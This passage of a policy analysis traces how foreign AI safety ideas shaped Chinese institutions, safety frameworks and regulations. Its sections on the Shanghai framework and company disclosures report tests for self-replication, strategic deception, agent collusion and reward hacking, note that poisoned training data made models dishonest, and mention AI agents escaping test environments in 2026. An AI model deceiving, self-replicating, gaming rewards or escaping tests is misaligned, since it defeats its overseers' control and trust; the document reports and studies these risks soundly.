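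But the people who lead CnAISDA have gained influence at home. In March 2026 TC260 created a working group for AI safety, a subject it had previously handled together with quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs. Both were on CnAISDA's list of leaders. At the group's first meeting, Zhou asked it to anticipate frontier risks and to explore how countries could recognise each other's test results.

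The same subjects came up at the July session in Shanghai. Participants discussed mutual recognition of standards, and a researcher from Zhou's laboratory presented a "maturity model" for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. In April, TC260 had made maturity assessment one of its priorities. CnAISDA thus gave people close to the drafting of Chinese standards a chance to try out their ideas on foreign experts.

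It is harder to show that Zhou and Wei owe their positions to CnAISDA. Zhou runs one of China's leading state laboratories and Wei comes from the think tank that does much of the country's safety testing, so TC260 would probably have chosen them anyway. The other vice-chairs come from a police research institute, the national computer emergency centre and a state body that evaluates information security. The working group's priorities for 2026, which include agents, AI companions, data protection and guardrails, mostly concern products already on the market.

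Singer and colleagues suggest that the group may have influenced Xi himself. They cite the official summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025, two months after the launch, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". (TC260 adopted its principle on loss of control five months later, so the Party's wording may have shaped the principle from the start.) But neither Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, nor Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he was once president, appears among CnAISDA's leaders or founders. In July 2025 Zheng warned publicly that self-improving AI could escape human control, which suggests that this concern had reached the leadership through someone outside the group.

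By July 2026 Xi was talking publicly about loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. She doubted that the reference showed concern about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand the term. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group gave a simpler explanation in the same forum, writing that Chinese models had nearly caught up, so their risks no longer seemed distant.

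CnAISDA therefore still seems to be mainly a point of contact for foreign partners, while its leaders' established positions are in TC260, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Being the recognised contact for foreign institutes can make an adviser more useful to a ministry, and helping to write standards can make the same adviser more useful for foreigners to meet. A testing budget or a joint test with a foreign institute would be much better evidence that CnAISDA matters in its own right than another well-attended panel.

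### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also begun to offer other countries an institution it designed itself. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference where CnAISDA held its plenary. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai.

According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. Any state can join. WAICO's three priorities are to train people and share technology with developing countries, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work on AI. The agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI, but none of the priorities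 involves testing models.

WAICO is almost the opposite of the safety institute network, which links technical bodies from a small group of mostly rich countries that compare ways of testing models made by a few companies. Most of the governments in WAICO have no frontier developer to test and are more worried about being left out. Training and cheap access to models may well be more useful to them than an evaluation of biological weapons risks.

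The design also suits China. Chinese companies would be the obvious suppliers in any matching scheme, and SESEC wonders whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have not been very successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most.

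Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system, which is slightly at odds with China's insistence that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not seem to object. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

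By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said China, as host, had been the first to ratify the agreement. The ministry's spokesman, quoted by Yicai, said the next step was to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Russia have signed, but no member of the G7 has. Of the ten founding members of the safety institute network, only Kenya has joined.

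## How did company safety commitments and risk frameworks cross over?

CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can test a Chinese model, but only its developer or a regulator can hold it back. Several leading Western developers have written policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, that state which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the developer would hold a model back. Chinese companies have signed commitments that draw on this idea, and the Shanghai laboratory has written a full framework, but no leading Chinese company had published its own by the end of 2025.

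### The foreign original

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of a risk framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. A developer starts by naming a capability that would make some severe harm much easier. It tests its models for that capability, usually before release and sometimes during training, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model gets close to having it. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reaches this threshold needs better protection against theft and misuse.

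METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies. Nine of them set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

These promises are looser than they sound. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many companies write that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken their promises. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

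### The promise made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to adopt this approach. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists continuous risk assessment, thresholds for acceptable risk and greater transparency among the commitments. The companies also agreed to publish their frameworks and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring an extreme risk under control (quoted in UKTN, 2024).

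Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. The organisers had approached others before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic (MLex, 2025).

By that December, METR's list of companies with frameworks included Nvidia and Magic but none of the three Chinese signatories. AI Frontiers had already reported that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments. In all, eight of the 20 signatories were missing from METR's list, including five non-Chinese companies.

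### The domestic pledge

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments launched by the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT under the industry ministry's guidance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces the pledge in English. It lists DeepSeek and MiniMax under names an English reader could easily miss, "Beijing DeepQuest" (a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name) and "Shanghai Xiyu". Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not on the list.

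| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If safeguards are not enough | Don't develop or deploy the model | No commitment |
| Publication | A safety framework | Governance measures, and the model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Testing | Red-team for severe threats | Red-team before a release or update; for large models, give priority to reasoning and to fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
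| Organisation | Assign responsibility inside the company | Name a leader and set up a specialist team |
| Data | No separate commitment | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt operational data |
| Infrastructure | Protect unreleased models from theft | Run regular penetration tests; plan for incidents |
| Open source | No separate commitment | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Research | Study risks to society | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |

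Singer found some identical wording in the Seoul and Chinese texts and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese drafters may also have drawn on older texts. The Seoul text has a promise similar to their pledge to help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society", but American companies had already promised much the same at the White House in July 2023.

The "baselines" are all that remains of the thresholds. A company doesn't have to publish its baseline, make it measurable or do anything in particular when a model crosses it. It could test a chatbot thoroughly for bad medical advice, never check whether it helps someone make a pathogen, and still keep the pledge.

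Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The mix of signatories may be another reason. A promise about frontier models would have meant little for signatories such as China Mobile and the facial recognition company Megvii, but nearly all the signatories handle sensitive data. Companies also had to do little extra to meet the added commitments on data and infrastructure, because Chinese cybersecurity and data laws already required much of this.

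CAICT then reintroduced some of what the commitments had left out. It asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test datasets. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, it also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which include thresholds that the signatories had not promised to set.

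Neither pledge carries a penalty, but Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives the Alliance's text more weight than a purely private promise. In 2019 and 2020, the Alliance's working groups made recommendations and wrote an industry pledge that became a foundation for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, the 2024 pledge would matter more as an early draft of regulation than as a promise. However, AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of commitments in 2025, so even the best-known signatory evidently felt free not to take part.

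Singer also describes a habit of launching a domestic version of an idea, in the Party's language, shortly before joining the foreign version. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. MiniMax and 01.AI did something similar, signing the Alliance's pledge in December and the Seoul commitments in February. None of the other companies that had signed only the Alliance's pledge joined the Seoul commitments in February.

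### Red lines and yellow lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which restored both missing parts. It sets thresholds and calls for developers to stop if a model crosses the most serious ones.

A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. The yellow line has an acknowledged foreign relative. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper the laboratory cites as a guide for its work, presents the line as a way to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's. (The 45-degree line represents safety and capability rising together.)

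The framework draws its lines based on where people will use the model, who or what could cause harm with it, and what it can do. It then places the model in a green, yellow, or red zone for each type of risk. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and control access. In the red zone, the developer suspends development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

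A model that can explain known software flaws but can't exploit them would probably be green for cyberattacks. If the company's next model could complete several stages of an attack unaided, it would cross a yellow line, and the company would check users' identities, block suspicious requests and release the model only through its own service. If later tests showed that the model could disable a power grid despite those measures, it would be red, and the company would withdraw it while looking for better safeguards.

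A model can also change zones even if its abilities stay the same. If the company dropped the identity checks, the yellow-zone model would become more dangerous. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, starts from capability thresholds and then prescribes safeguards, although the practical result may often be similar.

### What the tests found

Alongside the framework, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its tests of 18 models, 13 open and five proprietary, for seven types of risk. Eight came from Alibaba or DeepSeek and the rest from American companies and France's Mistral. None crossed a red line:

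| Risk | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research beyond human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical threats | Yellow not ruled out for most |
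| Several AI agents colluding in fraud | Not graded |

The researchers did not grade collusion because it depends on how agents interact, which a test of one model's abilities can't determine. They also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

The biological result shows the difference between a laboratory's framework and a company's. Two months earlier, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's weapons threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. The Shanghai researchers reached a similar conclusion about most of the 18 models they tested, but the models belonged to others and the finding did not require anyone to act. Even a red result would only have been a warning. The laboratory trains its own models, called Intern, but did not include any in the test.

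In an updated edition in February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, on five of the seven risks, but ran no new biological, chemical or collusion tests. The overview of experiments no longer assigns zones, which makes it harder to tell how far the newer models had moved.

The expanded cyberattack benchmark has 32 simulated environments. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than older ones. In the deception tests, flaws in just 1 to 5 per cent of the training data made a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

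This edition also tested remedies. One training method cut the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62 per cent without weakening its general abilities. Written safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against picking up bad habits from their own memories and tools. Foreign frameworks often describe such remedies as future research, so the Chinese team was adding to what it had borrowed.

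### Models that anyone can download

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters (the weights). Liu and colleagues report that by late 2025 open models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The Shanghai framework's yellow zone suits open-weight models badly because its main measures are identity checks, filters and oversight of deployment, and a developer loses all three once it has published the weights.

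In November 2026 Concordia AI and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, published a companion for open models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It changes what each zone requires:

| Zone | Shanghai framework | Version for open models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine use with monitoring | Full release, if even versions with the safeguards removed are acceptably safe |
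| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled use | Staged release, or access for vetted users |
| Red | Suspend development or deployment | Suspend release; if the weights are already public, platforms and others have to limit the damage |

Developers should therefore judge a model much more by what a well-funded attacker could make it do after further training than by how well it refuses harmful requests at release. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They recommend setting the yellow and red lines lower for open models than for closed ones, and say that removing hazardous material from the training data is one of the most durable defences.

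This is probably the most substantial Chinese adaptation of the foreign frameworks, since it keeps the link between tests and safeguards but redesigns the safeguards for a different way of releasing models. It still draws on work from abroad, including OpenAI's experiments in deliberately making an open model more dangerous, and on feedback from Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers of the Singapore report.

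Two of its choices are convenient for Chinese developers. It leaves out loss of control, arguing that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes the problem worse. But if an openly released model misbehaves, nobody can recall every copy. It also recommends lighter measures for releases well below the capability of the best closed models. A company some way behind its American competitors can therefore do less, even if its model is more dangerous than anything it has released before. Stelling and colleagues criticise several Western frameworks for similarly measuring risk against competitors, because all companies' standards can then slip together.

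Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, society's ability to absorb harm, so better-defended societies could tolerate a more capable model. This is hard to apply to a model with published weights, because the same model could be used against a bank in Shanghai or a hospital in a country with weak cyber defences.

### The two-week delay

Z.ai had already tried something like the yellow zone. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A year earlier, no model in the Shanghai evaluation had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

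Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as their practical example. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then widened access through its own service and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. It also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia AI published its joint framework with Z.ai three months later, so Wagner was not entirely detached, but his claim is specific enough for others to check.

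It is less clear how much the delay achieved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Two weeks give defenders some time to find and repair flaws, but the model is just as capable afterwards and anyone can try to remove its safeguards. Announcing the length of the delay in advance also suggests that Z.ai expected to publish the weights almost whatever the tests found, whereas a framework with a real red line would have made publication depend on the results.

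Z.ai also has not promised to do the same next time. The November framework consists of recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not commit in it to following them.

### What other companies disclose

Chinese companies have taken up foreign safety techniques much more readily than foreign frameworks. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba published a safety report with a state standards institute. According to Concordia AI's summary, Alibaba described extensive attacks by its own testers before release, an improved version of a Meta tool for screening prompts, and "constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. Alibaba tailored its training data to Chinese regulations and did not discuss catastrophic risks in the report.

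The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compared eight companies in November 2025. It names a framework for each of the five Western companies, including xAI, but none for Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

Companies disclosed more about their safety work in 2026, though mostly piecemeal. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek had explained how it reduces reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task properly. Two weeks later it reported that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in Kimi. Signing seems to be a poor guide to what a company does, since Moonshot took this step without being one of the Alliance's first signatories, while DeepSeek was one and has not published a framework.

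A framework is meant to specify what test result would make a company delay a model. A new department or a training technique can reduce risk, but outsiders can't infer from either what result would make ByteDance or DeepSeek delay one. DeepSeek may also run dangerous-capability tests that it doesn't publish, as some people have claimed anonymously. If so, it gets some of the safety benefit, but nobody else can check the results.

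Concordia's own monitoring gives outsiders some evidence about model safety. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could come from changes in the tests, since Concordia had launched a new version of the monitoring platform in July. Developers whose models cross the threshold face no automatic consequences.

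### Could China make frameworks compulsory?

Some AI safety researchers abroad argue that China should require safety frameworks by law and could do so with powers it already has. They use Chinese documents to try to show that these frameworks, a practice from San Francisco, would serve the Chinese government's stated aims.

In April 2025, Xi called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. China had revised its national emergency plan that February, and Concordia AI notes that the plan lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Emergency response includes prevention under Chinese law, so it can cover tests done before anything has gone wrong. TC260's framework also names some of the dangers that Western companies test for, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

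Chinese regulators already make chatbot providers test for 31 kinds of content risk before launch, which is a heavier burden than American or European rules on catastrophic risk. Companies that can do this could presumably also write a safety framework and run some tests for biological risks. Doing so would give China protection against a disaster that would hurt Chinese people too, and would make its appeals for international cooperation more credible.

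The argument is stronger on legal power than on practice. A company can run a content test with a thousand questions, an answer key and some staff to mark the answers. Testers need biologists and long trials to find out whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and they need to keep their methods secret because a company could train its model to pass a published test. The content rules also don't cover models that a laboratory uses only internally.

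The documents also may not mean what foreign readers hope. "Early warning" in a Party text can refer to floods, bank failures or protests. Regulators built their demanding content tests because the Party cares intensely about content. The tests show what regulators can do when they have that motive, but not that anyone in the leadership is as worried about biological weapons.

If China copied the Western approach, it would have to decide who sets the thresholds. Western frameworks let each company set its own, so a company can place them just above its latest model's capabilities. TC260 already sets pass marks for chatbot answers, so a Chinese regulator might be quicker to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, if people could agree on a test.

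## How much do borrowed ideas shape binding rules?

Foreign ideas are easy to find in China's safety frameworks, company pledges and expert draft laws, none of which is binding, but harder to find in its binding rules. The best evidence comes from two regulations that the CAC drafted, on recommendation algorithms (2021) and on synthetic media (2022). *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows parts of both back to their sources. Sheehan found foreign research and examples at several points, but most of the events that produced the rules were Chinese.

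### Working backwards from the final text

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. For each term, concept and requirement in a regulation, he looked for earlier appearances in state media, academic work, company reports and previous rules. He also talked to advisers who had helped draft the regulations.

The method works best on unusual terms. "Algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) is distinctive enough that Sheehan could trace when state media started using it. Between 2014 and 2016 the term appeared every couple of months, usually in passing. Then in December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the magazine Caijing that his news app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked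 recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, ending with a call for better regulation.

This sequence shows when the Party became interested and largely explains why. Toutiao had let software choose which news people saw, so the Party could no longer hold a person responsible for the choice. The Party didn't need a foreign idea to object to that. Sheehan also treats the choice of subject as evidence of domestic motives, because recommendation algorithms barely featured in foreign debates about AI governance. A government that mainly wanted to lead those debates would have started with a different subject.

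Other parts of the regulation have different origins. Article 20 requires companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation of food delivery that went viral. It described couriers who ran red lights to meet the apps' deadlines. The following July the State Council told platforms to improve these algorithms, and seven agencies told them to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. The CAC's regulation came next. Advisers who worked on it told Sheehan that the investigation and the outcry over it were the reason for Article 20. This is the strongest link in his study because the timing, the content and the advisers' testimony all support it.

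Foreign ideas had some indirect influence here. Renwu's journalists drew on Chinese sociologists, who often cited American scholars such as Nick Seaver, known for his work on algorithms as culture. But the couriers' deaths would surely have caused an outcry even without Seaver's work.

A ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices probably came from the market regulator, which was already running a campaign against big technology companies. The ban appeared in the text when the regulator became a co-signatory. Advisers compete with ministries over what goes into a regulation, and a ministry can ask for a clause in return for its signature.

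### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The regulation on synthetic media has a more international history:

| Date | Event | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | A Reddit user who puts celebrities' faces into pornography gives deepfakes their name | American website |
| August 2018 | Chinese state media first mention deepfakes, in a story about a US military research project to detect them | American research |
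| February 2019 | "Face Change Bro" swaps one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series, then apologises within two days | China |
| April 2019 | Legislators add a ban on faking people's likenesses to the draft civil code | China |
| August 2019 | Zao, a face-swapping app, tops Apple's Chinese app store within days | China |
| November 2019 | The CAC and two other agencies require labels on false audio and video made with deep learning | China |
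| May 2020 | Tencent's research institute proposes the term "deep synthesis" | Chinese company, in a report that also surveys American and European bills |
| December 2020 | The Party's Central Committee asks for rules on "deepfakes" | China |
| January 2022 | The CAC publishes draft rules on "deep synthesis" | China |

Tencent owns a film studio, a streaming service and some of the world's most successful online games, so it stood to gain a lot from AI-generated media. It also had reason to fear a regulation written with pornography and fraud in mind. In its report, Tencent called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for the whole technology and described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. It acknowledged the dangers, including election interference, but advised governments not to rush.

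State media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before this report. Twenty months later it was in the title of a draft regulation. Sheehan could not establish how it got there. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or the drafters may have picked up a term that was already circulating.

Tencent's new term may have led to broader regulation than the company wanted. The Central Committee had asked for rules on deepfakes, which at the time mostly meant swapped faces. Tencent had included text generation and image enhancement under the term to show how useful the technology was, and the CAC adopted both the term and its broad definition. The CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway, but a narrower term would have made one harder to justify.

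Foreign sources mostly contributed information. Almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and one cited a video by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's own employer. Carnegie has an interest in finding that Chinese policymakers read American think tanks, though Sheehan doesn't claim that the video affected the rules. The demand for regulation came from Chinese scandals. The rules' main purpose came from the Party's wish to control information, and their name came from a Chinese company that wanted to get rid of a foreign word.

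### Did New York inspire the algorithm registry?

The algorithm registry is the most important thing the two regulations created, and the part with the most plausible foreign model. While the CAC was consulting on the first regulation, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The directory describes each algorithm's purpose, roughly how it works and sometimes the data it was trained on. The public entries in China's registry contain much the same information.

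China had its own precedents, however. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. Liu argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. Chinese officials had also long registered things, from books to websites, and the CAC had set up a register of blockchains in 2019. The CAC could therefore have reached the same design without New York's example. One expert's remark is weak evidence, because a single regulation can involve more than a hundred outside experts.

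If New York did inspire the registry, the CAC changed its purpose. New York's directory lets citizens see how their government uses algorithms, whereas China's registry mainly lets the government see how companies use them. The CAC collects far more than it publishes, including lists of training datasets. In 2023 its officials also began refusing to accept chatbot filings until they were satisfied that the models were safe, which made the registry work more like a licensing system, a function New York's directory doesn't have.

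### The case that experts have little influence

Sheehan's examples offer plenty of support for the view that borrowed ideas have little influence on binding rules. Outside experts succeeded when the Party already wanted a regulation, and they contributed a name, a clause or perhaps a form to fill in. This happened in 2021 and 2022, before the more cautious period in which Geopolitechs sees little effect from academic debate.

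Ideas about frontier AI have made less progress than ideas about deepfakes. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law adds no duties for developers and is in a chapter called "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity", according to AI Safety in China. A November 2025 report by CAICT, an influential think tank, gave loss of control medium-to-low priority, below data leaks from chatbots, partly because CAICT also considered how mature the technology was. The report did not discuss biological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

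CAICT's ranking may change as models improve, because it takes into account likelihood and maturity, which both rise with model improvements. The ranking also predates the summer 2026 escapes from test environments.

Zhou Hui, who led work on the Academy of Social Sciences' draft law, has proposed a much stronger measure that would give the State Council legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. His essay on the proposal, summarised by AI Safety in China, cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. But he acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, let alone one that grants this power.

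The more powerful parts of the government have other worries. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He was worried about a hostile country using a model, which is a different problem from humans losing control of one. Advisers concerned about loss of control can't count on much help from industry either. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance duty and give it little priority as research.

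The AI rules that Chinese companies must follow are largely political. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined the standards for generative AI that took effect that November. These treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Alliance's safety commitments contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Chinese experts can discuss catastrophic risk with Americans and also help write political tests at home, but so far political concerns have shaped binding rules much more than catastrophic risk has.

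On 14 September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) explains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just urged AI companies to slow down, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had agreed with him. If the Chinese government shared the laboratories' fears, it could have said so then.

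Beijing's response is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei had also asked the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Any Chinese spokesman would have rejected that request, whatever he thought about the risks.

### The case that they have more

China's leaders now talk about AI risk in terms that only experts used a few years ago. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top officials, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. According to Concordia AI, AI safety also entered national security and standards plans in early 2025. After his April 2025 warning, Xi raised loss of control in January 2026 at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, according to DigiChina. In July he told an international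 audience that AI should "always remain under human control".

Sheehan's method also works on Xi's July speech. Xi asked officials to pay attention to AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), and TC260's 2025 framework uses the same two Chinese words to name two of its three families of risk. Xi's speechwriters may well have taken them from the framework or from someone who had worked on it, but others use these words too, so the match is suggestive at best. Even if they did, that would show only that Chinese experts had influenced Xi, and the experts could have developed these categories without foreign help.

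The Straits Times shows that official documents have also paid more attention to loss of control. The 2024 framework mentioned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence could come before this. An expert commentary on the CAC's website then linked the framework's new principle on loss of control to threats to human survival. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

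These guidelines are more specific than the framework but do not have the status of a departmental rule. They list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Given that context, the term probably means something like an agent deleting a customer's files, and only on a loose reading would it include a machine that seeks power. Counting mentions of loss of control in official texts therefore exaggerates how far the foreign idea has spread.

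Almost none of this is binding, but the earlier regulations also began with non-binding texts, such as the AI Industry Alliance's pledge. The committee behind the pledge, headed by Shi Lin of CAICT, was formed in early 2019, when the CAC asked the Alliance to study AI and online content. The committee also drafted technical requirements for recommendation algorithms and collected examples of deepfake software. The Central Committee asked for regulation of both technologies in December 2020, and the CAC finalised the first regulation a year later.

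Nearly three years passed between the CAC's request and a binding text. Loss of control entered TC260's framework in September 2024, so on the same timetable it would not appear in a binding rule until mid-2027. The comparison is rough, because the CAC had wanted to control online content from the start and may never want to regulate loss of control as much. Still, the lack of a binding rule by late 2026 is only weak evidence that the advisers lack influence. Sheehan reports that TC260 is already using the framework's list of risks to plan new technical standards. Shi also leads a newer Alliance committee on AI safety and security.

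### Why influence is hard to prove

A Chinese rule that follows a foreign one may have no connection with it, because Chinese and foreign regulators often face the same problem and find the same answer. Officials in New York and Beijing both wanted to know which algorithms were in use, and a list is the obvious way to find out. Regulators also react to the same events. Deepfakes, ChatGPT and the AI agents that escaped their tests in 2026 alarmed officials in many countries within weeks.

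Chinese officials also have little reason to credit foreign sources, and this habit of omission makes foreign influence look smaller than it is. When the CAC published its draft on deep synthesis, an accompanying article presented it as a response to the Central Committee's call for action on deepfakes. Official histories of regulations normally credit the Party in this way, whoever supplied the details. Chinese journalists freely cited the US military and American universities in 2018 and 2019, but TC260's 2026 framework attributes what are almost certainly foreign experiments to unnamed "industry reports".

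Foreign observers probably overestimate how much borrowed ideas shape binding rules. Sheehan, who advises Americans on whom to meet in Chinese AI policy, warns that the people best placed to talk to them often have no real power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk. The CAC wrote most of the binding rules, but as far as he knows it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. Some scholars also advertise their work as government advisers. An analyst who relies on interviews will therefore hear a lot from people who enjoy foreign contact and believe their advice mattered.

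Even identical words can mislead. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied which words appear near "safety" in official EU, American and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and scored pairs of words by how much more often they shared a window than chance would predict:

score = log [ p(x, y) ÷ ( p(x) × p(y) ) ] ÷ ( −log p(x, y) )

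Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain one word, p(y) the share that contain the other, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. Words that appear together only by chance score 0, and words that always appear together score 1. If anquan appeared in 20 per cent of windows, "stability" in 5 per cent and both in 2.5 per cent, the pair would occur two and a half times as often as expected by chance and score about 0.25.

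The closest word to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use a shared vocabulary to regulate different things. Part of the difference must come from the choice of documents, since the EU's AI Act is largely a product safety law and was bound to mention health. In the Chinese texts, "stability" also scored only slightly higher than "evaluation" (0.226). But the study is still a good reason not to treat every Chinese document about AI anquan as evidence of a borrowed Western idea.

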